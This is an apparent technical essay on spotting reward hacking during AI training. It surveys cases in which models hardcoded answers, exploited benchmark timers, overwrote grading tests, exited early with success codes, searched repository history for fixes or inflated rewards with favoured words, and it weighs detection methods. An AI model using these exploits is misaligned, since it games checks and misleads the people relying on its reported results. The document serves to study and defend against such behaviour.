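In the September 2025 revision, *Towards Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking, Verification, and Optimization*, Lange, Sun and colleagues ran an improved system on the 200 tasks of Levels 1 and 2 and got an average speedup of 3.13. After they excluded 88 tasks as contaminated, the average fell to 1.49. Two of the kernels they give as examples of cheating had speedups of 124 and 51, which together would add almost 0.9 to an average over 200 tasks.

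The kernel with a speedup of 124 was written for a task that includes a softmax, a function that rescales a list of numbers so that they add up to 1. Here the list has only one entry, so the softmax always returns 1, and the kernel hardcodes that value. Its answer is correct, but the speedup has no practical use because the result is a constant.

The other example multiplies a diagonal matrix by an ordinary one. PyTorch's reference code builds the full diagonal matrix and needs about N²M operations for matrices of size N × N and N × M. The kernel scales each row instead, which takes NM operations. This shortcut is legitimate and works for any input, and the same task produced the Level 1 maximum in the table. The revision still counts the task as contaminated because the reference code was so wasteful. A broken correctness check, a pointless task and a slow baseline can all produce speedups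 of 50 or more, and you can't tell from the score which is responsible.

Errors without extreme scores were probably much more common. Kang's *AI Agent Benchmarks Are Broken* reports that 31% of the Sakana kernels graded as correct were wrong. Only about half of the 17,481 supposedly correct kernels in Sakana's public archive ran faster than PyTorch, so most of the wrong ones are unlikely to have had extreme scores.

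A later study, *Improving Efficiency of GPU Kernel Optimization Agents using a Domain-Specific Language* (2026), reviewed the supposedly correct kernels in the archive for each of 59 tasks, starting with the fastest. It rejected kernels that gamed the benchmark or merely called PyTorch, and continued until it accepted one or ran out. This method needs no threshold, but it leaves kernels slower than the accepted one unchecked. Stanford Scaling Intelligence Lab's *KernelBench v0.1* also advises people to inspect high-scoring kernels and compare them with what the hardware can do.

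### Training on speedups

*CUDA-L1* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses the same benchmark for reinforcement learning and rewards each kernel with its speedup over the PyTorch reference. In the first version, 82 of the 250 kernels exploited a flaw in the timing.

KernelBench started and stopped its clock on the GPU's main stream, which is one queue of work. The exploiting kernels ran the computation on extra streams they created, so the clock stopped before the work was done. The overall speedup was 18. If that is the average over all 250 kernels, and the others averaged about 3, the exploiting ones must have averaged nearly 50. The final version, which waits for every stream, has a median speedup of 1.42 and a 75th percentile of 2.25.

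With an exploit in a third of the kernels, an ordinary z-score would miss those kernels because of masking. Comparing each score with the median would have revealed them easily, as would any fixed limit based on what a good kernel can achieve.

Li and colleagues then built several defenses to check sudden speedups. If a kernel's speedup is above 3, or more than twice the previous maximum, the program measures it again on another GPU of the same type and accepts the result only if the two measurements differ by less than 10%. This works well for catching measurement noise, which rarely repeats, but an exploit of the timer produces the same speedup on every GPU, so this rule alone would have accepted all 82 kernels.

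As a second defense, an "adversarial" language model reads the code when the reward jumps and judges whether the kernel exploits the scoring. Its prompt includes the three most similar known exploits, which should help most with variants of exploits that someone has already found. Li and colleagues describe how this check works but give no detection or false alarm rate with that description.

The third defense standardizes the reward and clips the result to between -1.5 and 1.5. Li and colleagues justify this limit by saying that a 1.5-fold speedup is already significant, but the limit is in standard deviations, not speedup. An alarm has to use the value from before this step, as with any clipped reward.

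Even with these defenses, the published results include a maximum speedup of 120 at Level 2. They also include a speedup of 64 on the diagonal matrix task, which is presented as a success. In its revised paper, the Sakana team, which was also looking for reward hacking, lists a very similar kernel as an example of cheating.

Other exploits in kernel training never reach a high score. *Kevin* (2025), another project that trains a model to write kernels, found that a small model often copied the PyTorch reference. A copy runs as fast as the original, so its speedup is about 1. But *Kevin* explains that when all the other attempts fail, the copy is the only one with a positive reward, and normalization turns that reward into a very large advantage. Several of the six exploits in *Fine-Tuning GPT-5 for GPU Kernel Generation* (2026) also still use the original PyTorch operator for the real computation,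 for example by adding a custom kernel that only copies the result.

A jump can also show up in an average over many tasks. *Through the looking glass of benchmark hacking*, by Adams, Patankar and Martin, describes a reinforcement learning run at the AI company Poolside. Over one weekend, the model's score on SWE-Bench Pro, a benchmark of software repair tasks, rose 20% to about 64%. That would have put it first on the leaderboard, ahead of much bigger models. The team became suspicious because the model's scores on other benchmarks had not made a similar jump.

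The cause of the jump was easy to find. The task files included the project's later version history, and the model searched it for the official fix. Each rollout either passed or failed, so none had an extreme score. After the team removed the history, a review of samples found further exploits that the jump had not exposed, such as searching the web for the fix.

### How common such exploits are

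The cases above are ones that somebody noticed, so they are weak evidence of how often exploits come with extreme scores. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) includes a study that measures this more systematically. The study first appeared at ICLR 2026, a machine learning conference, as *Reward Hacking in Self-Improving Code Agents*. Three models repeatedly rewrote code to raise a public score, for 100 steps per run, and the researchers checked the results against a private score.

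On 43 KernelBench tasks, the public score was a kernel's speedup in isolation, and the private score was the speed of training a whole model with that kernel. On ten tasks from ALE-Bench, which poses problems such as scheduling and packing, the private score used many more test cases than the public score. Zhao and colleagues count a run as reward hacking if its public score improves and its private score does not. By this definition, 73.8% of the KernelBench runs and 46.8% of the ALE-Bench runs were reward hacking.

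| Hack rate without any countermeasure | KernelBench | ALE-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 81.0% | 43.3% |
| GPT-5.1-Codex | 70.5% | 55.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 84.0% | 33.3% |

The definition of a hack is broad. It includes a kernel that is truly faster in isolation but too small a part of the whole model to matter, and a solution that happens to suit the public test cases. These rates are therefore not comparable with METR's, which count deliberate attempts to cheat.

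The size of the gains matters more for a tail alarm. Zhao and colleagues also report how far the public improvement exceeded the private one, as a multiple of the baseline. On KernelBench, this gap averaged between 0.70 and 0.96 across models. For example, a kernel that is 1.8 times as fast in isolation but brings no gain in training has a gap of 0.8. A quarter of the kernels in CUDA-L1's final results had speedups above 2.25, so a typical hack from Zhao and colleagues' study would not have looked unusual among them. GPT-5.1-Codex had the lowest hack rate on KernelBench but the largest average gap, so the number of extreme scores may be a poor guide to how common hacking is.

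The problem grew with the length of the run. After ten steps on KernelBench, the share of tasks with a public improvement was 26.4 percentage points higher than the share with a private one. After 100 steps, it was 57.8 points higher.

The study also tested a simple alarm. Whenever a candidate beat the previous best public score, the model reviewed the run's history, including code changes and scores, and judged whether it was exploiting the benchmark. The review then added a warning to later prompts but did not block the candidate. In other runs, the same review took place at random steps for comparison.

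| When the model reviewed the run | Hack rate, KernelBench | Hack rate, ALE-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 78.5% | 44.1% |
| After 10% of steps, at random | 81.6% | 39.8% |
| After 15% of steps, at random | 61.5% | 42.7% |
| After 20% of steps, at random | 79.9% | 53.6% |
| After every new best score | 59.1% | 64.8% |

Reviews after new best scores lowered the hack rate by 19 points on KernelBench and raised it by 21 points on ALE-Bench. Both results probably contain a lot of noise, because randomly reviewing 15% of steps helped a lot while reviewing 10% or 20% did not help at all, with no obvious reason for the difference. ALE-Bench also had only ten tasks. The results reflect the reviewer as much as the trigger, because the model was judging its own work and was still trying to raise the same score.

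A trigger that fires on each new best score fires rarely if candidates don't get better on average as a run goes on. The expected number of new best scores in 100 steps is then 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/100, or about 5. A run that makes real progress has more.

*KernelArmor* (2026) uses the same trigger but responds more strictly. A Claude model improves a kernel over eight rounds. An independent verifier checks every correct candidate that would become the new best, and the loop accepts only those that pass. It rejected one kernel with a 6.4x speedup because an integer would overflow on very large inputs. This was probably a bug rather than an exploit, but the speedup still wasn't real progress. The verifier looks for memory and thread errors, so a safe kernel that returns a constant could still pass if the constant is the right answer to the task.

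Selecting for a score does not always increase reward hacking. *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (2026) applied the design of Zhao and colleagues to a series of agents, each rewritten from earlier agents that had earned high grades. On 38 combinations of kernel and training task, the later agents hacked less than the earlier ones. The grades did not cover kernel writing, so this result may be weak evidence about a policy that trains directly on speedups.

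### Two exploits in video games

Two cases from video games show how much an exploit's reward can vary. In 2018, Patryk Chrabąszcz, Ilya Loshchilov and Frank Hutter trained networks to play Atari games with evolution strategies, a method that makes random changes to a network and builds on the versions with the highest scores. In Q*bert, one network finished the first level and then jumped around seemingly at random. A bug that the researchers could not explain then kept the game from moving on to the next level, made the platforms blink and raised the score to nearly a million points.

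The exploit failed in many games: when the researchers ran the same network 30 times from different starting conditions, 22 games ended with a low score. The median score therefore looks normal, even though the maximum is enormous. If the other eight games all scored about a million, masking would hide them from an ordinary z-score, but a robust z-score would easily detect them.

The exploit in CoastRunners, a boat racing game, produced a much less conspicuous score. The game gives points for hitting targets along the course, and OpenAI reported in 2016 that its agent had found a lagoon where it could circle and repeatedly hit three targets as they reappeared. Its boat caught fire, crashed into other boats and never finished the race, but the agent scored about 20% more than human players on average.

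An alarm that used human scores as its baseline would probably not have gone off for the CoastRunners boat. If human scores have a standard deviation of 10% of their average, a score 20% above average is only two standard deviations out, and a skilled honest agent might reach it. Anyone who watched the boat for a minute would have seen the problem. METR points out that the CoastRunners agent also differed from current models in that it could not have known what its designers wanted. When o3 was asked, after one of its exploits, whether it had followed the user's intention, it said no ten times out of ten.

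### Who noticed, and when

Only exploits that someone found during optimization say anything about early warning, and there are few of them.

| Case | Ordinary score | Exploit's score | Who noticed | When |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 on RE-Bench | Varies by task | In one task, almost no run time | METR staff | After the runs |
| Sakana's kernels | Median speedup of 1.52 on successful tasks | Up to about 150 | Outside users | Days after publication |
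| CUDA-L1, timing flaw | Median speedup of 1.42 after the fix | 18 overall | The developers | During initial training |
| CUDA-L1, delayed computation | Same | Not reported | Outside users | After the code was public |
| Poolside's model | About 20% lower | 64% of tasks solved | The developers | During training, after a weekend |
| Q*bert | Low in 22 of 30 games | Nearly a million points | The researchers | In games by a trained network |
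| CoastRunners | Human average | 20% higher | The researchers | In a trained agent |

In the second CUDA-L1 case, the code returned an object that did no work until the correctness check read its contents, after the timer had stopped. An exploit like this should produce very high speedups, but the developers, who had already dealt with one timing exploit, learned of it from users on GitHub.

In the remaining two cases, CUDA-L1's first exploit and Poolside's, neither team used a formal threshold. The detection delays are unknown because neither team reported when the first exploiting rollout occurred. By the time the teams noticed, Poolside's exploit was common enough to move the average of a whole benchmark, and CUDA-L1's was in a third of the kernels.

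However, the hack rate across all of CUDA-L1's rollouts may have been much lower than a third. There are 250 kernels and 250 tasks, so each kernel is presumably the best of many attempts at its task. If each task had 100 attempts and 0.4% of them were exploits, about a third of the tasks would have at least one exploit, which would usually be the fastest kernel. A tail alarm is meant to catch exploits when they are about that rare. The saved rewards from such a run could show how many steps earlier the alarm would have gone off.

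## Exploits that left no extreme scores

METR's score rule failed on tasks with capped scores, because a successful cheat there scored the same as a correct solution. Many training rewards are also capped. A check for extreme rewards can also miss an exploit that earns a small bonus on many rollouts or shifts the whole reward distribution upward at once. In most of the published cases, another measure changed instead, such as a pass rate, a word count or answer length.

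### Pass-or-fail graders

*Mitigating Reward Hacking with RL Training Interventions* introduced a coding environment in which the small model Qwen3-4B can overwrite the tests that grade it. The grader calls a function named run_tests(), and if the model's solution defines its own function with that name, it replaces the real tests. The prompt includes the function's name but doesn't describe the loophole. A response earns 0.5 points for correct formatting and 3 more for passing, so a correct solution and a successful cheat both get 3.5.

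Before training, the model tried to overwrite the tests in only 0.09% of its responses. With 256 rollouts per training step, that is about one attempt every four or five steps, so the first attempt probably came near the start of each run. Within 80 to 100 steps, the model had learned to cheat in every run without a countermeasure. On evaluation problems, the trained models cheated 79% of the time. In another 14% of responses, they solved the problem but overwrote the tests anyway. Models trained without the loophole did this about 0% of the time.

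The mean reward rose a great deal, but the highest possible reward stayed at 3.5 throughout training. The untrained model solved about 12% of the evaluation problems, which corresponds to a mean reward of about 0.9. With 93% of responses passing, the mean is about 3.3. In a group of 16, the only response to pass gets an advantage of 3.9 whether it cheats or solves the problem honestly. The variance rule in rlwatch would not have fired either, because the variance can't triple from its level at the model's initial 20% pass rate on the training problems.

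Cheating can be common even when it earns no reward. In *From Rebound to Remedy*, Wu and Tang (2026) gave two other small models write access to the test function, with nearly the same rewards. In the first ten steps, many rollouts rewrote the tests, but the model's own solution failed the new checks. The models then went back to trying to solve the problems until about step 25, with little success. After that, they returned to rewriting the tests, this time with print statements that can't fail. Both models went through the same three phases with five random seeds.

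| | Phi-4-mini | Llama-3.2-3B |
|---|---|---|
| Hack rate after training with write access | 99.9% | 78.9% |
| Problems the same model solves when the tests are locked | 1.2% | 1.9% |
| Problems solved after training with locked tests | 15.2% | 6.8% |

If all of Phi-4-mini's code compiled and all its cheats worked, its mean reward would be about 3.5, compared with about 1.0 after honest training. A limit on the plausible pass rate, based on a run with locked tests, would therefore have caught the exploit once it had spread. But during the first ten steps, the rewards were low and looked like those of a weak model that wasn't cheating. A text search for solutions that redefine the test function would have found the attempts immediately, but only if somebody had thought of that loophole.

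Wu and Tang also found that scarce honest reward is a warning sign, which can be checked without knowing the exploit. Given easier problems, Phi-4-mini kept solving them and never went back to cheating, but the weaker Llama model did. They then limited how many correct rollouts per step could influence the update, to between 50 and 10 out of 256, and cheating returned sooner at lower limits. A low honest pass rate is therefore a reason to watch a run more closely, though it doesn't predict when the exploit will appear. Deng and colleagues point out that onset times vary widely with the curriculum, learning rate and number of rollouts, even for the same initial policy.

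Wu and Tang computed a "shortcut" direction in the models' activations from pairs of sentences that differ only in whether they express taking a shortcut. Scores along this direction closely tracked the hack rate. Hacking rollouts scored higher than other rollouts, with an AUC of 0.97. Control directions for verbosity, formality and code style did little better than guessing, with AUCs of 0.51 to 0.57.

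Held-out tests, which the policy doesn't see, offer a simpler comparison. A typical hack passes the visible tests and fails the held-out ones. But *EvilGenie* (2025), a benchmark of reward hacking in coding, also found hacks that failed the visible tests, so an audit of passing rollouts alone will miss some. In reasoning tasks, the loophole may be in the training data, such as a hint that gives away the answer. *Detecting and Suppressing Reward Hacking with Gradient Fingerprints* (2026) shows training accuracy rising steeply in such runs while test accuracy stagnates or fluctuates. This gap is informative as long as the test problems don't contain the same hint.

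Anthropic researchers studied reward hacking in the company's production coding environments in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (MacDiarmid and colleagues, 2025). One cheat ended the test program early with the exit code that signals success, which the grader counted as an ordinary pass. The study found that learning to cheat can make a model misaligned in other ways too, and the model's scores on misalignment evaluations worsened at about the time it learned to cheat. Detecting an exploit late may therefore result in a model that is misaligned in other ways, as well as a wasted training run.

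An audit of agent benchmarks suggests how often such loopholes exist. In *Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops*, Zhong, Segal and colleagues (2026) told three frontier models to look for shortcuts in 1,968 tasks that an agent solves in a computer terminal. The models could not see the grading code. A language model judge read the 4,848 attempts that passed and classified 75% of them as hacks. These hacks came from 323 tasks, 16% of the total. In the widely used Terminal-Bench 2.0, 13 of 89 tasks were hackable. The researchers checked 49 of the hackable tasks by hand and found no false positives.

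The models had instructions to cheat, so the audit measures whether cheating is possible rather than whether a policy would cheat unprompted. Still, if 16% of training tasks are hackable, a batch of 16 random tasks has a 94% chance of containing at least one.

Whether a hack produces an extreme score can depend entirely on the grader's scale. One task asks for a virtual display that supports three screen resolutions. An agent instead replaced the program that lists the resolutions with a script that prints the three expected lines, and it received an ordinary pass. The same paper describes a similarly blatant hack on a GPU task with a speed-based score, where an agent slowed down the reference program and got a reported speedup of 93,862.

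### Small bonuses on many rollouts

OpenAI's models began to mention goblins, gremlins and other creatures increasingly often in late 2025. According to OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026), no spike in a training metric pointed to the cause. After the launch of GPT-5.1, use of "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175% and use of "gremlin" by 52%. The company investigated because users complained that the model was overfamiliar, and a safety researcher who had noticed a few mentions of goblins asked for the word to be included in the check.

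The cause was a reward for a "Nerdy" personality that users could select. Nerdy responses made up 2.5% of ChatGPT's output but contained 66.7% of its mentions of goblins, about 78 times as many per response as the rest of the output. OpenAI's coding agent Codex then compared training outputs that contained the creature words with outputs on the same task that did not. In 76.2% of the datasets, the Nerdy reward gave higher scores on average to the outputs with those words.

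OpenAI writes that it had unknowingly given "particularly high rewards" to creature metaphors, but it doesn't report the size of the bonus. Even a small one would be enough to spread a habit. Suppose a goblin adds 0.2 standard deviations to an output's reward. About 1.7% of outputs with goblins would then score as high as the top 1% of ordinary outputs, so reading the highest-scoring rollouts would turn up hardly more goblins than reading random ones. Training would still slightly reinforce every goblin.

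Comparing averages works much better. With plenty of goblin-free outputs for comparison, about 200 outputs with goblins are enough to detect this bonus with 80% power at the 5% significance level. If the word isn't known in advance, a program could test 10,000 words at once and correct for the number of tests, which raises the requirement to about 730 outputs per word. A run with 1,024 rollouts per step takes about 700 steps to produce that many if the word appears in one output in 1,000, and about 70 steps if it appears in one in 100.

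The habit also spread to outputs that never received the reward. As creature words became more common under the Nerdy prompt, they increased by nearly the same proportion without it. OpenAI suggests that later training on the model's own outputs reinforced the words. No statistic of the Nerdy reward could have shown this spread. By the time OpenAI found the cause, GPT-5.5 was already in training, and it mentioned goblins more often than GPT-5.4 had.

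Learned reward models can have similar quirks. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes one that came to favor responses containing apologies. The policy's internal states differed clearly between affected and normal responses, although the published example compares only eight of each. The Qwen3-4B project also includes a medical chat environment whose reward deliberately includes a bonus for sycophancy.

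To study such biases under controlled conditions, *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* presents an environment called CHERRL. One language model judge gives each output a clean score, and a second checks for a planted feature:

proxy reward = clean score + 0.5 · [1 if the feature is present, otherwise 0]

The four biases favored particular words, friendly closing phrases, self-praise, and a fixed output format. The researchers trained Qwen3-4B with each bias on instruction-following tasks (VerInstruct) and on medical questions (HealthBench). The policy learned to exploit the bias in six of the eight runs.

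A bonus of 0.5 is large if clean scores run from 0 to 1, as they appear to. Any output with a reward above 1 must then have received the bonus, so a fixed limit could catch it. This works only because CHERRL adds the bonus on top of the judge's scale. A judge with a natural bias would give higher scores to the answers it is biased toward, but within the usual range.

The study dates the onset of hacking to when the average bonus reaches a threshold between 0.08 and 0.12 and the feature appears in at least 15% to 30% of high-scoring outputs. Since each bonus is 0.5, 16% to 24% of all outputs already have the feature when the average bonus reaches its threshold. The reference date is the one that most combinations of thresholds give.

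| Run | Odds ratio in the first 60 steps | Onset of hacking (step) | Onset according to the log-reading agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| VerInstruct, self-praise | 0.53 | 478 | 482 |
| HealthBench, self-praise | 0.57 | 460 | 454 |
| VerInstruct, format | 0.86 | 301 | 383 |
| HealthBench, words | 0.91 | 91 | 86 |
| HealthBench, tone | 1.02 | 68 | 75 |
| VerInstruct, words | 1.09 | 116 | 132 |

The odds ratio measures how easily the policy finds a bias. It compares the odds of the feature appearing in successful answers with the odds in unsuccessful ones. When the ratio is near or above 1, successful answers contain the feature at least about as often as unsuccessful ones, so ordinary training doesn't suppress it. Biases with such ratios took hold within about 120 steps. Self-praise, which was more common in unsuccessful answers, took more than 450. Six runs are too few to establish a precise relationship,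 but the odds ratio can be measured long before a bias takes hold, at least if someone already suspects that bias.

How fast a bias spreads after the onset seems to depend on how reliably the model can produce the feature. In five of the six runs, the feature became at least 40% more common over the next 100 steps. The exception was the format bias. When asked to produce each feature, Qwen3-4B managed the format 66% of the time and the others at least 95% of the time. A larger bonus brought the onset forward, but the format still took about 140 steps to go from 20% to 30% of outputs, whether the bonus was 0.3, 0.5 or 1.0. A tail alarm measures only the size of an exploit's reward, so it may be a poor guide to how quickly the exploit will spread.

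The last column of the table shows the results of an agent that read the training logs. It saw the prompts, outputs, rubrics and proxy rewards, but not the clean scores or the bonus. The agent compared early and late outputs, formed a hypothesis about what had changed, measured how common that feature was at different steps, and narrowed down when the change began. The best version found the hacking in all six runs, with a total error of 120 steps, 82 of them in the format run. In that run, the bias spread so gradually that the reference date could be anywhere from step 301 to 443 depending on the thresholds, and the agent's answer was within that range. Its total error was 11 steps when measured against such ranges.

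General-purpose coding agents had total errors of 198 to 420 steps. Two simpler monitors, which read fixed samples from the log, missed the hacking in three of the six runs. One of them was also given the proxy rewards, which didn't help. The log-reading agent cost about five cents per run.

These are good results for finding when a finished run went wrong, but the agent could compare the suspicious steps with outputs from long after the onset, which a live alarm can't do. The test also left out the two runs without hacking, so the agent's false alarm rate is unknown.

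### Gradual overoptimization of a reward model

With a learned reward model, there may be no distinct exploit. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, the classic account, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) used a reward model with 6 billion parameters as the "gold" standard and had it label pairs of responses. They trained smaller proxy models on those labels, then trained a policy on a proxy's scores. The average proxy score kept rising, while the average gold score rose and then fell.

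If d is the square root of the KL divergence between the trained policy and the initial one, the gold score follows these formulas closely:

best-of-N selection: d · (α − β · d)

reinforcement learning: d · (α − β · log d)

The constants α and β depend on the size of the proxy model and its training data. Under the second formula, the gold score peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1) and returns to its starting value at d = e^(α/β). The KL divergence at that point is e² (about 7.4) times its value at the peak. For best-of-N selection, the factor is 4. A team that knew both constants could work out when to stop optimizing, but fitting them requires gold scores.

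The average proxy score eventually grew roughly in proportion to d. A simple shift of all the rewards would produce the same pattern. If rewards are normally distributed with standard deviation σ, the way to raise the mean with the least KL divergence moves the entire distribution up by

σ · √(2 · KL)

which is proportional to d. The median, the 99th percentile and the maximum all rise by the same amount. In a batch of 1,024, the maximum stays about 3.2 standard deviations above the median, the kurtosis stays at 3, and the tail index doesn't change. Real training doesn't follow this path exactly, and Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning uses far more KL divergence than best-of-N selection for the same gain. But nothing in their results requires the upper tail to thicken.

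An alarm with a fixed baseline would react to the shift just as it would to a real improvement, and an alarm that adjusts to the current median would react to neither.

Gao and colleagues also worked out what would happen if the proxy were the gold score plus independent, normally distributed noise. When the gold score is normal too, each extra point of proxy score brings, on average,

gold variance / (gold variance + noise variance)

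points of gold score. With equal variances, half of every gain is real. The gold score would then rise more slowly than the proxy but never fall. Since it did fall, the proxy's errors must have had a different distribution or depended on the kind of response. Both are possible without a visible heavy tail in the rewards, as the earlier examples with dependent errors show.

The pattern extends beyond the methods of 2022. Wang and colleagues' survey describes it as remarkably consistent across alignment methods and model sizes. Direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains on preferences without a separate reward model, also shows the pattern, sometimes before the first pass through the data is complete. The medical run in *Rubric Dropout*, described earlier, is an example from 2026.

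Sahoo and Shenk (2026) give a more extreme example in *Better Call Reward*. They trained an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model on yes-or-no legal questions, using a reward based on citations, legal jargon and length, but not on correctness. The smoothed proxy reward climbed steadily from −0.5 to 1.7, while a correctness score stayed near zero. Accuracy on 320 test questions fell from 50% to 7%, almost entirely because the model stopped giving an answer. The share of responses with a properly formatted answer fell from 90% before training to 11% afterwards.

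The reward clipped each of the three features at three standard deviations from its initial average, so no response could score above 6. Citations and jargon, which had been rare, developed longer upper tails, but the spread of response lengths shrank by about 60%. The average length rose from 136 tokens at step 5 to about 250 in the second half of training, when most responses stopped at the 256-token limit. An alarm based on growing variance or a growing tail would have missed this, but the share of responses at the length limit, or without an answer line, would have revealed it quickly.

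Sahoo and Shenk can't tell whether the policy learned to avoid answering or ran out of space before it reached the answer line. They also tracked the correlation between proxy reward and correctness, which stayed around zero. A correlation that low is a useful warning, but measuring it requires correct answers for at least some prompts. For open-ended tasks, the closest substitute is to score a sample of rollouts with a second reward model or judge that has no influence on training, and track the gap between its average score and the average proxy reward.

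### Surprise on a single prompt

A binary reward can't be extreme in itself, but it can be surprising for a particular prompt. If a policy passes a task after failing every previous attempt, that pass is an outlier for the task. An alarm could count such first passes.

The Qwen3-4B coding environment shows how little history there is to rely on. It has 992 training problems and uses 16 per step, so each problem comes up once every 62 steps. When the cheating took hold, between steps 80 and 100, the policy had seen most problems once before, with 16 attempts. At 95% confidence, sixteen failures rule out only pass rates above 17%. The next table shows how often a policy that doesn't change fails all 16 attempts on the first visit and then passes at least once on the second.

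| Honest pass rate per attempt | 0.1% | 1% | 5% | 10% | 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No pass in the first 16 attempts | 98% | 85% | 44% | 19% | 3% |
| At least one pass in the next 16 | 2% | 15% | 56% | 81% | 97% |
| Both | 2% | 13% | 25% | 15% | 3% |

When a policy solves a problem 5% of the time, a surprising first pass happens by luck in a quarter of cases, so a single first pass is nearly useless as a warning of an exploit.

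The number of first passes is more informative. Suppose that of the 16 problems in each step, the policy cannot solve eight, passes four at a rate of 5%, and passes four at a rate of 75%. The average pass rate is then 20%, as it was for the untrained Qwen model on its training problems. Without an exploit, five steps of second visits produce about five first passes. If the policy finds a cheat that works on every problem and uses it in 2% of its rollouts, that count rises to about 17, while the overall pass rate rises only from 20% to 21.6%. The rise in pass rate would be too small to notice, because the mix of easy and hard problems in five random steps makes the rate fluctuate by about 3.6 points. Counting first passes removes most of that fluctuation because it compares each problem with its own past.

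Legitimate progress can look almost the same, though. Suppose the policy has found no exploit but has improved since the first visit. Problems that it solved 5% of the time now have a 10% pass rate, and half of the previously impossible ones have a 2% pass rate. Five steps then produce about 13 first passes, and the overall pass rate rises by 1.75 points. Training is supposed to produce this kind of improvement, so the alarm would go off in most successful runs.

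Requiring several passes at once filters out lucky passes. Whatever a problem's pass rate, an unchanged policy has less than a 1 in 3,600 chance of failing all 16 attempts on one visit and passing at least eight on the next, so a run of 200 steps would probably not produce any false alarms by chance. The rule is useful when the policy has learned to exploit a faulty grader on one problem, since one problem among 992 hardly affects the average. But a policy that has just learned the right algorithm for a problem can also go from zero to eight passes.

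The difficulty of the problems that the policy begins to pass may help to distinguish honest progress from cheating. Honest progress should mostly start with problems slightly above the policy's current level. A cheat like overwriting run_tests() works equally well on the hardest problems, so those would start to pass at the same time as easier ones. The method is weakest on problems that the policy already solves often, because a few cheats there are impossible to spot in the pass rate. It is also least needed on those problems, since Wu and Tang's results suggest that cheating grows mainly where honest reward is scarce.

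ImpossibleBench, which *Signed RL Environments* (2026) describes, removes the ambiguity by using tests that no honest solution can pass, so any pass is a cheat. A training program could include one such task in every step and exclude its rollouts from the update, so that training doesn't reinforce the cheat. With 16 attempts per step and a hack rate of 2%, the first pass would come after about four steps on average. However, the task has to share the flaw, so it would reveal a cheat that works on the whole test system but not one that depends on a mistake in a single problem's tests.

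Some training sets contain impossible tasks by accident. *Occamy-1.0* (2026), a report on an agent model, gives the example of a task that required an invalid tool. A policy could still pass it in some of 16 attempts by directly reading the database behind the service. A program that selects tasks or rollouts by pass rate might keep the task as a good training example.

A task can go without a single pass even if it isn't hard. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes using language model judges to check groups without a successful rollout for unclear requirements, broken environments and grading errors, as well as real difficulty. If someone repairs a broken grader during a run, honest solutions that used to fail will start to pass, possibly in all 16 attempts. An alarm based on first passes should therefore reset a task's history whenever its grader or environment changes.

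## Checking an alarm: exploit, breakthrough or noise

An alarm only shows that a score is unusual. The policy may have found an exploit, or it may have made a real advance, such as a faster algorithm than any earlier rollout used. The grader may be wrong, for example because the task is too small to time accurately. If the grader is noisy, an ordinary rollout may have scored high by luck.

Four checks help to separate these causes. In order of cost, they are to score the rollout again, compare the score with what is possible, have an independent evaluator grade the rollout, and read it. The first three typically turn out like this:

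| Cause | Second score | Hard limit | Independent grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance | Lower | Rarely broken | Ordinary |
| Grader fault | Same | Sometimes broken | Ordinary |
| Exploit | Same | Sometimes broken | Usually poor |
| Real advance | Same | Never broken | Excellent |

A grader fault tends to become an exploit during training, because once a faulty score gives a rollout a large advantage, the policy produces more rollouts like it.

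### Scoring the rollout again

Suppose a language model judge gives normally distributed scores, and half of their variance comes from the judge's own inconsistency. If the judge rescores a rollout that first scored 4 standard deviations above the mean, the second score will average about 2 standard deviations above it. An ordinary rollout has about a 1% chance of reaching 4 standard deviations again, so a second score that high nearly rules out chance.

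A learned reward model normally gives the same text the same score every time, so rescoring helps only if the program first changes something that shouldn't matter, such as the text's layout.

Repeating a measurement doesn't expose a systematic fault. When the Stanford Scaling Intelligence Lab revised KernelBench, it found dozens of tasks that ran in microseconds, where the fixed time needed to launch a GPU program could make up most of the measured time. A second measurement would include the same launch time. The lab enlarged the tasks so that most take between 1 and 15 milliseconds. One went from 0.013 to 6.97 milliseconds.

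METR's quality filters earlier removed 43 KernelBench tasks. In some, the correct outputs were within the error tolerance of zero, so a kernel that returned only zeros would pass every time.

### Limits that no honest rollout can beat

KernelBench v0.1 includes a worked example of a physical limit. The task is to multiply two 4096 × 4096 matrices of BF16 numbers, which take two bytes each, on an Nvidia H100. With the standard method, each of the 4096² results needs 4096 multiplications and about as many additions:

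operations: 2 · 4096³ ≈ 137 billion

The H100 can do at most about 990 trillion such operations per second, so the arithmetic takes at least 0.138 milliseconds. The GPU also has to read both matrices from memory and write the result:

data: 3 · 4096² · 2 bytes ≈ 96 MB

Moving the data at 3.35 terabytes per second takes at least 0.029 milliseconds. The other work takes at least 0.138 milliseconds, and the two can overlap, so the minimum total time is 0.138 milliseconds. Any faster result is wrong, regardless of how it ranks among the other results.

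For example, if PyTorch needs 0.2 milliseconds, no correct kernel can be more than 1.45 times as fast. A speedup of 2 is therefore impossible here, though it would look unremarkable among CUDA-L1's final kernels. On a task with an inefficient reference program, even a speedup of 50 can be legitimate.

A result beyond the hardware limit is stronger evidence of an exploit than one beyond a statistical threshold, because ordinary rollouts eventually pass any statistical threshold, and setting that threshold depends on an uncertain estimate of the tail. The hardware limit needs no calibration rewards, doesn't become outdated as the policy improves, and still works if every rollout uses the exploit.

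The limit depends on what counts as a legitimate method. Strassen's algorithm replaces eight block multiplications with seven, and one round of it would lower the limit to about 0.12 milliseconds. A kernel that converts the numbers to an 8-bit format could be about twice as fast, but it would no longer do the requested calculation. The limit also assumes perfect use of the hardware and no launch overhead, which real kernels don't achieve, so the lab treats even a time right at the limit as a reason to investigate.

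Some tasks have logical limits on what a policy can achieve honestly. For example, it can't pass contradictory tests or collect more points than a game contains. A reward model's score or a judge's opinion of an essay has no such limit, because an honest answer could get any score. Staying within a limit is also weak evidence that a policy is honest, since a kernel that exploits the task by copying the PyTorch reference still runs far slower than the hardware allows.

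### Independent grading and reading

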